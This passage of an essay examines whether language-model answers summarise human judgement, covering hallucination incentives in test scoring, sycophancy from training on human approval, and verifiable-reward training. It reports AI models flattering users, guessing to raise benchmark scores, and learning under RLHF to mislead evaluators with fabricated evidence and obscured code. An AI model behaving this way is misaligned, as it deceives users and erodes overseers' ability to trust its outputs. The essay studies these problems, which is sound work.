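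The argument also applies only to models that remain calibrated to their training text. A program that answers from a list of known birthdays and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent one. It would be poorly calibrated to the text, because it would give that reply far more often than the reply appears there. Post-training can therefore reduce these errors by moving a model away from the frequencies in its training text.

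Asking a model the same question several times can help distinguish an invented fact from a popular misconception. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, a model gave three different dates, but a model that has learned the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis will tend to repeat it. Researchers use inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations, though a consistent answer can still be wrong.

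### Why tests reward guessing

Models learn little from text about when to admit ignorance, because people who don't know the answer to a question on a forum usually don't reply. Developers have to encourage such admissions during post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage them by giving one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

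Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets 4 of them right, so it scores 64 despite giving 36 false answers. A company that wants to lead the rankings has a reason to prefer the second model. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

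They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" still scores nothing. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. The cost rises to 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula) and to 9 points at 90%. With the 75% threshold, the cautious model would still score 60, but the guesser would lose 108 points for its false answers and end up with −44.

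The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected test score, but not how much of models' guessing results from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues didn't train the same model under both kinds of grading and compare the results. Human ratings may also encourage overconfidence, so tests are probably not the only cause.

### Whose judgement is an invented citation?

Some errors have no obvious counterpart in human judgement. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the word has only one. Models probably find this difficult because they may process the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled out the word in its reasoning, counted correctly. The idea that models summarise human judgement doesn't predict the wrong count, because there is no reason to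 think that many people made the same mistake.

Invented citations are a more serious problem because they look like reports of what people have written. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented court cases that they believed were real. No legal writer had written about these cases, so they don't represent anyone's judgement, whether as the majority view of legal writers, an average of their opinions or a sample of what they wrote.

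The argument about birthdays doesn't fully explain such citations either. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles tend to appear more than once in training text, so there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about them. An obscure paper that nobody else has cited may be an exception.

A defender of the summary reading could reply that the model has summarised the form of citations but not their content. Waldo and Boussard's results partly support this. The chatbots had learned the format of a citation, the kind of title a paper in the field might have, and even which scientists publish together. Suppose 20 research groups have each published five papers, and a model has learned all the groups and titles but not which group wrote which paper. If it paired groups with titles at random, 19 out of 20 citations would be wrong, although every part of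 them came from people.

This describes well how an invented citation can arise, but the citation still doesn't summarise anyone's judgement. A summary can contain something no individual said, like the average of 4 in the invented poll about the PSA test, but that average correctly describes the hundred answers taken together, and anyone with the data can check it. A title paired with the wrong authors doesn't correctly describe any set of papers.

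The reply also applies to too many cases, because everything a model writes, including its correct citations, has a form learned from people. If copying that form is enough to make an answer a summary, we can no longer use the summary reading to predict which answers will be wrong. Calling an answer a summary also no longer gives readers a reason to trust it, because they rely on a citation for the claim that a particular source exists. A convincing form can make the error harder to notice. *New sources of inaccuracy* suggests that the authoritative style of hallucinated text may invite trust or shallow processing.

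A better defence is that the summary lies in the model's probabilities. Asked who wrote one of the hundred papers, the model might give each of the 20 groups a probability of 5%, which would accurately reflect how little it had learned about who wrote the paper. The software then picks one group, and the user sees a single name without the 5%. So a model can combine what it has read quite faithfully and still give an answer that is almost certainly false. On this defence, a version of the pooling claim still describes what training produces, but the user can't take each answer as a summary.

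### How much depends on training choices?

Models with similar knowledge should invent answers about equally often if missing text made invention unavoidable. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 unpublished questions, which models must answer in their own words without tools such as web search. The firm reports how many answers are correct and what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong guesses as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly.

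Late in 2026, this rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although only one model answered more questions correctly than it did.

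September results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) show how far knowledge and guessing can diverge. The last column of the table can be derived from the two before it.

| Model and month of report | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50% | 15% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48% | 4% | 2 |
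| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58% | 11% | 5 |

The two months aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed some questions in October, added others and corrected ambiguous ones. But within each month, the model that answered more questions correctly also gave more wrong answers. When the test first appeared, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that Grok 4, from the company xAI, and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%.

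These results suggest that gaps in the text help determine how many questions a model can't answer, while training choices affect how it responds to them. The hallucination rate covers only those questions, so it depends mainly on how often the model tries to answer them instead of declining. Training can evidently change this a great deal, since Argon declined to answer nearly all the questions it couldn't get right.

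The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of training, because the companies don't publish all their training data and their models differ in other ways. The firm also describes wrong answers as guesses, although a model may have learned some of them from mistaken text. Argon gave only about two wrong answers per hundred questions in October, so such errors can't have been common in those results. But the test wasn't designed to find popular misconceptions, so these errors might be more common elsewhere.

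Artificial Analysis now rewards caution in its overall ranking, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Correct answers on this test contribute up to 10 of the ranking's 100 points, and a low hallucination rate contributes up to 5. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 40% of the questions. If it guessed at all of those and was right a quarter of the time, it would gain one point for accuracy and lose five for hallucination.

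Caution also leaves users with fewer definite answers. In September, Argon gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-6 Astra, but it left more than 40% of questions without a definite answer, compared with about 18% for Astra.

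## Which errors come from training on human approval?

Annotators can catch misconceptions that a model learned from text, but training on their ratings can also add new errors. The model learns only from the ratings, which record what people approve of, and people may approve of an answer that they would not judge to be true.

Suppose the 60-year-old man has a moderately raised PSA test result and asks a chatbot whether he has cancer. One possible answer is that he almost certainly does. Another is that he probably doesn't, because most men with such a result don't have it, but that he needs more tests. The second answer is right. Suppose also that 100 annotators choose between the two answers. Thirty know the second is right and choose it. The other 70 don't know which is right, and 55 of them choose the first because it sounds more certain, while 15 choose the second.

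The wrong answer wins by 55 to 45, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, strong optimisation (k = 10) would make it give the wrong one 88% of the time, even though none of the annotators believed it. If someone had asked them directly whether the man had cancer, 30 would have said "probably not" and 70 "I don't know".

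Annotators don't always reward confidence, and InstructGPT may have hedged too much because its contractors favoured answers that admitted uncertainty.

### What preference data rewards

People may also approve of an answer because it tells them what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When the researchers replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

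To find out whether annotators reward such behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

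In a second test, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored answers to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. Some answers persuasively endorsed the misconception and others corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Human judges also preferred the explained correction overall, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These judges had not stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes suggest that a well-written case misled them, rather than that they enjoyed being agreed with.

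Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) questioned how strongly people prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had an AI model grade how far each answer supported the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model's grades matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer.

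| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid annotators acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) | Visitors to the website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, more agreeable answers led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. How much people reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to judge, although these collections also differ in their questions and answers.

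Even a weak preference can matter because optimisation can amplify it, as the cancer example shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset with many valid claims might reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreeing brings approval.

Training on human approval is not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

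### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

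OpenAI's checks before the release failed for a related reason. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this test measured approval, so it was poorly suited to finding an error that people approve of. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It has since said that it will treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

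### When the crowd says the user is wrong

Researchers can use sycophancy to test the summary reading directly when a crowd has already judged the user's behaviour. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply and vote on the replies, and researchers usually take the top reply as the crowd's verdict.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They told the models to answer only with one of the forum's two verdicts. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases, whereas a model that matched the forum's verdicts would have cleared none.

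This test can reveal only mistakes in the user's favour, because the forum had blamed the writer of every post. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also included 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had cleared.

| Model | Cleared authors whom the crowd blamed | Blamed authors whom the crowd cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
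| Average of eight models | 44% | 25% |

Most models tended to side with the user, but Gemini tended to side against them, blaming nearly half of the people the forum had cleared. Sycophancy can't explain that result, so some of the models' disagreement with the crowd must have other causes, such as different moral standards or misreading of the posts.

To rule out a difference in standards, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 1,591 posts from the other person's point of view. In one post, the author refuses to help a mother who had said "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. The forum had cleared the original author, so a model that followed the forum's verdict would blame the mother. On average, 11 models cleared both sides in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash,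 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for a small Llama model.

The rewriting made this figure less reliable. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If the rewriting leaves out what the other person did wrong, a model may be right to clear both narrators. Using only faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, and 66% for DeepSeek-V3.

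The forum may explain part of the tendency. *Social Sycophancy* cites earlier work showing that the forum's readers clear the people who post disproportionately often. A model that had learned this from the text would tend to clear the user whenever it was unsure, even without training on human approval. This error could still fit the summary reading, because the model would be repeating the forum's usual verdict instead of its verdict on the particular case.

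In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals". The preference data in *ELEPHANT* support this only in part. For requests for advice, 38% of the answers people preferred validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the answers they rejected. The preferred answers were also slightly vaguer, but they were no more likely to accept the user's questionable assumptions. People's preferences therefore don't readily explain why the models accepted such assumptions much more often than human advisers did (88% compared with 60%).

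### How users respond

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version of the 51% study in *Science*, reporting three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told half the chatbots to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other half to treat them as the opposite.

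People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. These effects hardly changed when the researchers said a person had written the reply.

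The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. The experiments still show that users can give higher ratings to an adviser that contradicts most outside observers. Participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and its wording may help to hide the flattery. For example, Stanford (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

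It is debatable whose judgement a chatbot should match in such cases. Cheng and colleagues accept in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to Meng, that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. Close friends might have judged differently, and nobody yet knows whether the models' judgements would be closer to theirs.

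### Confidence and persuasion

Training on approval can also change how confident a model is. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated, but after post-training its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely.

The ideal formula for RLHF suggests one reason training on human ratings can make a model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 70%, and such answers are right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores this answer one point above the alternative and k is 2, its probability rises to about 95%. Such answers will still be right only 70% of the time unless the score carries new information about which answer is true. However, GPT-4's post-training included more than human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the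 change the ratings caused.

The Artificial Analysis results for newer models measure how readily models guess, not their calibration. But the wide differences between models suggest that current training doesn't have to produce overconfident answers.

If raters can't easily check an answer, training may improve the answer's persuasiveness more than its accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

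| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | up 18 points | 31% → 46% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The reading model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

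Nobody set out to train a deceptive model, and the reward came from people's good-faith judgements or from tests like those they would write. Both models had only about 7 billion weights, so the effect may differ in size in current chatbots. The result still weakens the trust claim, because even careful people's approval became a less reliable sign of accuracy once a model had been trained to maximize it.

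### What reduces these errors

Giving raters more time isn't enough by itself. The reward model in the first row of the table imitated people who had judged without a time limit, but evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers after training. The experiment doesn't show whether the evaluators would have caught the errors with more than three minutes. They might have, since the benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. But it is too expensive to collect such careful judgements for every answer a model produces in training.

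Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers had planted deliberately, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose by themselves.

Explicitly asking for truthful answers makes a reward model favour sycophantic ones somewhat less. Sharma and colleagues added such a request to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. When they used its scores to choose among a model's answers, the choices were less sycophantic than before. But the request doesn't enable a reward model to recognise every falsehood. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without this request chose a sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the attempts was truthful.

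Sharma and colleagues also suggest combining more people's preferences. This should help when raters make different mistakes, but in the invented cancer example a larger group with the same habits would still choose the wrong answer. Giving those annotators the option to say "I don't know" would stop 70 of them from voting on a question they couldn't judge.

The most promising results for reducing flattery come from training on examples of how people respond instead of on general approval. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer answers that validated the user where human advisers had done so, and answers that didn't where the advisers hadn't. Before this training, the model validated users nearly 60 percentage points more often than people did, both in general advice and in conflicts where a forum had blamed the user. Afterwards, it validated them slightly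 less often than people did. The same method barely changed how often the model accepted users' questionable assumptions. Telling models to validate less "when it is appropriate" worked badly, because they tended to apply the instruction either to nearly every request or to hardly any.

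## Does the summary reading hold for models trained on checkable results?

Flattery and a confident tone don't help a model when a program compares its answers with a known solution. Training on verifiable rewards therefore avoids much of the trouble with human approval. It is also a hard case for the summary reading, because annotators no longer judge each answer.

### How a program replaces the annotator

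Suppose a model in training has to find how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7. It writes eight attempts, each with its own working. A program checks only the final answers and gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that ends in 128, the right answer, and 0 to the others.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the credit for an attempt depends on how far its reward is from this average. The two successes are 0.75 above it, and the six failures are 0.25 below it. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successes and less likely to produce that of the failures, and moves on to other problems.

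If a model attempts a problem eight times and every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in eight, while one that solves it once in ten thousand has a 0.08% chance. So this training still depends on what the model learned from human text.

People also choose the problems. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined twenty released models, all trained on competition mathematics, where problems with known answers are plentiful. People design the check too. A check that compares only final answers rewards lucky guesses along with sound reasoning. The developers of these models also limited the length of each attempt, and unfinished attempts scored zero, so a model could raise its score just by finishing sooner. A proof checker examines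 every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

### A result that specialists did not expect

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, searches from both ends for two others that bring the total to zero. For n numbers this takes about n² steps, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method could bring the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. A similar hypothesis concerned the shortest routes between every pair of n places on a map, which standard methods find in about n³ steps.

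In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), with methods whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², but the hypotheses ruled out even an improvement this small. The new methods have such large overheads that they may be impractical in their current form.

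Specialists had reason to believe them, because decades of work had produced only smaller savings. Many other problems had also turned out to be equivalent to one of these two, so a real improvement on any of them would have improved them all. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, listed both among the three main hypotheses of their field. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, who had believed them too, published a note written two years earlier that called both "widely believed".

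No way of combining these opinions gives the right answer. If 95 of 100 specialists had believed the 3SUM hypothesis in 2025, both the majority view and the average view would have been that it was true. A model that reproduced the spread of opinion would have called it false 5% of the time, but it couldn't have offered a faster method, because none of the specialists had one. The technique for finding a knowledgeable minority, as in the example of Pennsylvania's capital, wouldn't have helped, because there was no such minority.

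The experts' agreement may also have been weaker evidence than one would expect from their number. The first reason in Gasarch's note was that many people had tried to find a faster method and failed. If most of them had tried similar approaches, their failures were not independent.

An internal Anthropic research model found the new method while an employee was using the model to investigate open problems in cryptography. Its task was to verify and improve constructions that relied on a related problem being hard, but it instead found a faster way to solve that problem, in a session that produced 16 million tokens without human input. Owain Evans's voting account was not meant for cases like this, because it concerns answers that a model gives without writing out its reasoning.

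Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the method. The proof checker Lean confirmed the main results, so readers can trust those results without knowing how many specialists agree. The discovery shows that a model can reach a correct conclusion that contradicts the expert consensus in a field. How much verifiable rewards contributed is unclear, because the account of the discovery doesn't describe how Anthropic trained the model.

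The exponential time hypothesis was disproved in the same month. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both found faster methods. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with the result, which has also been formalised in Lean. Gasarch had believed four such assumptions, and only one, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

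Other proofs from 2026 confirmed what specialists expected. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A summary of expert opinion could have been right about both conjectures, but would not have contained a proof of either.

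### Were the parts already in the literature?

The 3SUM result nevertheless drew heavily on published work. It adapts a method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The calculation branches repeatedly, and the new method follows only the branches that contribute to the entries it needs. Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into a calculation of this kind. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

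This is good evidence for the source claim, since most of what the model used came from people, but it doesn't support the pooling claim. Researchers had connected these problems mainly to show that many of them were hard. If a fast method for problem B would also solve problem A, and A is hard, then B must be hard too. But the same connection turns a fast method for B into a fast method for A. The model found a fast method for B, so the connections showed that related problems had fast methods too, the opposite of what most people had concluded from them.

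A result isn't a summary just because it builds on published methods, or most human theorems would be summaries too. But later models will be trained on text that includes the refutation, so they can give the right answer about 3SUM by repeating the new expert consensus.

### Does this training add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether training with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or brings out those it already has. If it gives the model new abilities, that would weaken the source claim, because some of what the model can do would come from its own trial and error.

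Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

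Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these figures to 95% and 0%. The average success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 47.5%. But in 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model can solve only one.

With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for 25 very hard problems that a base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The trained models' solutions were mostly ones the base model was already likely to write.

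Yang looked more closely at where the improvement comes from. The starting models had already learned to write out long reasoning, so they were not strictly base models. When attempts were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from how often the models finished within the limit. On one set of problems where training had helped under the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models scored 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens.

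Where the starting models already had enough room, training mainly made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Problems that a starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, 3.5% still counted as new successes after further attempts or a reading of the solutions.

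Training with tools may work differently. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, taught a model to answer questions by searching a collection of text. Some questions needed two searches, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on worked examples for the same 200 problems. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

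| Type of problem | Before training | After training on checked answers | After training on worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 73 |

After training on checked answers, the model solved five sequential questions that the original model had failed, and failed one that the original had solved. This could be chance, since it also gained three mathematics problems and lost three, although the training included no mathematics. The difference between the two kinds of training is clearer, with nine sequential questions solved only by the model trained on checked answers and one only by the model trained on worked examples. Even so, Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift towards strategies that the original model already used.

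Other work suggests that training can create new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on simple steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, which reports that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a middle position, accepting that this kind of training can help create abilities but attributing the strongest cases to combining it with search, interaction or new information.

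The evidence so far suggests that training on checkable results mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, with some exceptions. But Yue, Yang and Zhai tested models with at most 32 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to the much more capable models behind the 2026 proofs.

The dispute matters less for the pooling claim than it may seem. Suppose a base model gives a popular wrong answer 60% of the time, other wrong answers 38% and the right answer 2%. If the check scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, the ideal formula for reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 raises the right answer from 2% to 99.8%. Training has added no ability, since the model could already produce this answer, but the model now gives it almost every time because a program confirmed it.

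Under the same formula, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, which is the main argument that this training can't create anything new. Real training is less restricted, because practice on one problem also changes how the model attempts others.

### Questions that no program can check

Whether a model's answer can escape prevailing opinion in this way depends on what could show it to be right.

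| Question | What can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Do any three numbers on this list add up to zero? | A program |
| Does PSA screening reduce deaths from prostate cancer? | Trials that follow many men for years |
| Is this research paper good enough to publish? | Expert reviewers, who may disagree |
| Is a smaller risk of dying worth a risk of impotence? | Nothing, since it depends on what the man values |

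Only questions with checkable answers suit a training procedure that needs a quick verdict on every attempt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

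This gap concerns how well models perform, and a poor research paper isn't necessarily a summary of anyone's opinion. Reviewers can also give reasons for judging one paper better than another, even without a program to confirm them. In ethics, politics and taste, people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer, so a model's reply still depends on text, annotators and written rules. The summary reading is more plausible in these areas, although these sources give some people much more influence than others.

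A developer could extend automatic rewards to such questions by having another model grade the answers, but the grader's standards would still come from people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that when a reward is less independent of the model being trained, improvements depend more on patterns in the grader that the model can exploit.

Training on checkable problems might still change answers to other questions indirectly. Its effects clearly extend beyond the main subject of the training problems. In Yang's study, physics made up at most about 1% of the training problems for nearly every model whose developers disclosed the mix. Yet all sixteen models whose starting versions usually finished in time became more reliable at physics. Physics problems also have definite answers, so this result doesn't show how the training affects a model's opinions.

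The benefits look smaller outside such subjects. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* cites research in which reasoning learned from checkable problems helped models much less with general questions than with problems of the same kind. It also cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several non-mathematical abilities more reliably than supervised training did. Both findings are about how well models perform, not whether their moral or political views changed.

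Wang's test of moral sycophancy comes closer. DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason largely through verifiable rewards, cleared both sides of a conflict less often than DeepSeek-V3. The two models differ in other ways, so these rewards may not be the cause. A better test would give copies of one model different amounts of training on checkable problems, then ask each copy the same moral and political questions many times. A shift in the typical answer would mean that this training affects a model's opinions. Less variation among the answers would mean that habits suited to problems with one right answer had carried over to questions on which people reasonably disagree.

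## What kind of source is a model, and how far should it be trusted?

When no program can check a chatbot's answer, readers have to decide how much to trust it, and that depends partly on what kind of source they think a chatbot is. The man who asked about the PSA test would treat the same sentence differently if he found it in a table of statistics, read it in a library book or heard it from his doctor. Philosophers and social scientists have compared models to all three, but some think no familiar comparison gives a reason to believe what a chatbot writes.

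### A summary like a price

Farrell and colleagues point out that markets, bureaucracies and elections compress what many people know or want into something simple enough to use. A builder who sees the price of copper double can switch to plastic pipes without knowing whether a mine flooded or a new factory opened. They call such summaries lossy because the details they omit can't be recovered from the summary alone. On this view, a language model is a lossy summary of its training text. Unlike a price, it can rework that text on request, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

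The comparison also implies that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and Shalizi argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine.

The essay recommends examining what such a summary leaves out and who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, a few broad grades let buyers trade grain without inspecting it. But grain elevator owners could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to get the whole lot a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical. Rules for counting copied web pages or discarding annotators' disagreement also look technical, but they affect whose judgement counts.

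The comparison is less useful for deciding whether to rely on the summary. Traders lose money when they misjudge a price, but someone who posts a false claim about the PSA test loses nothing when a model learns from it. A statistics office usually publishes its definitions and sample size, while users of a chatbot see no sample size. Prices also change with every trade, while companies retrain their largest models only at long intervals.

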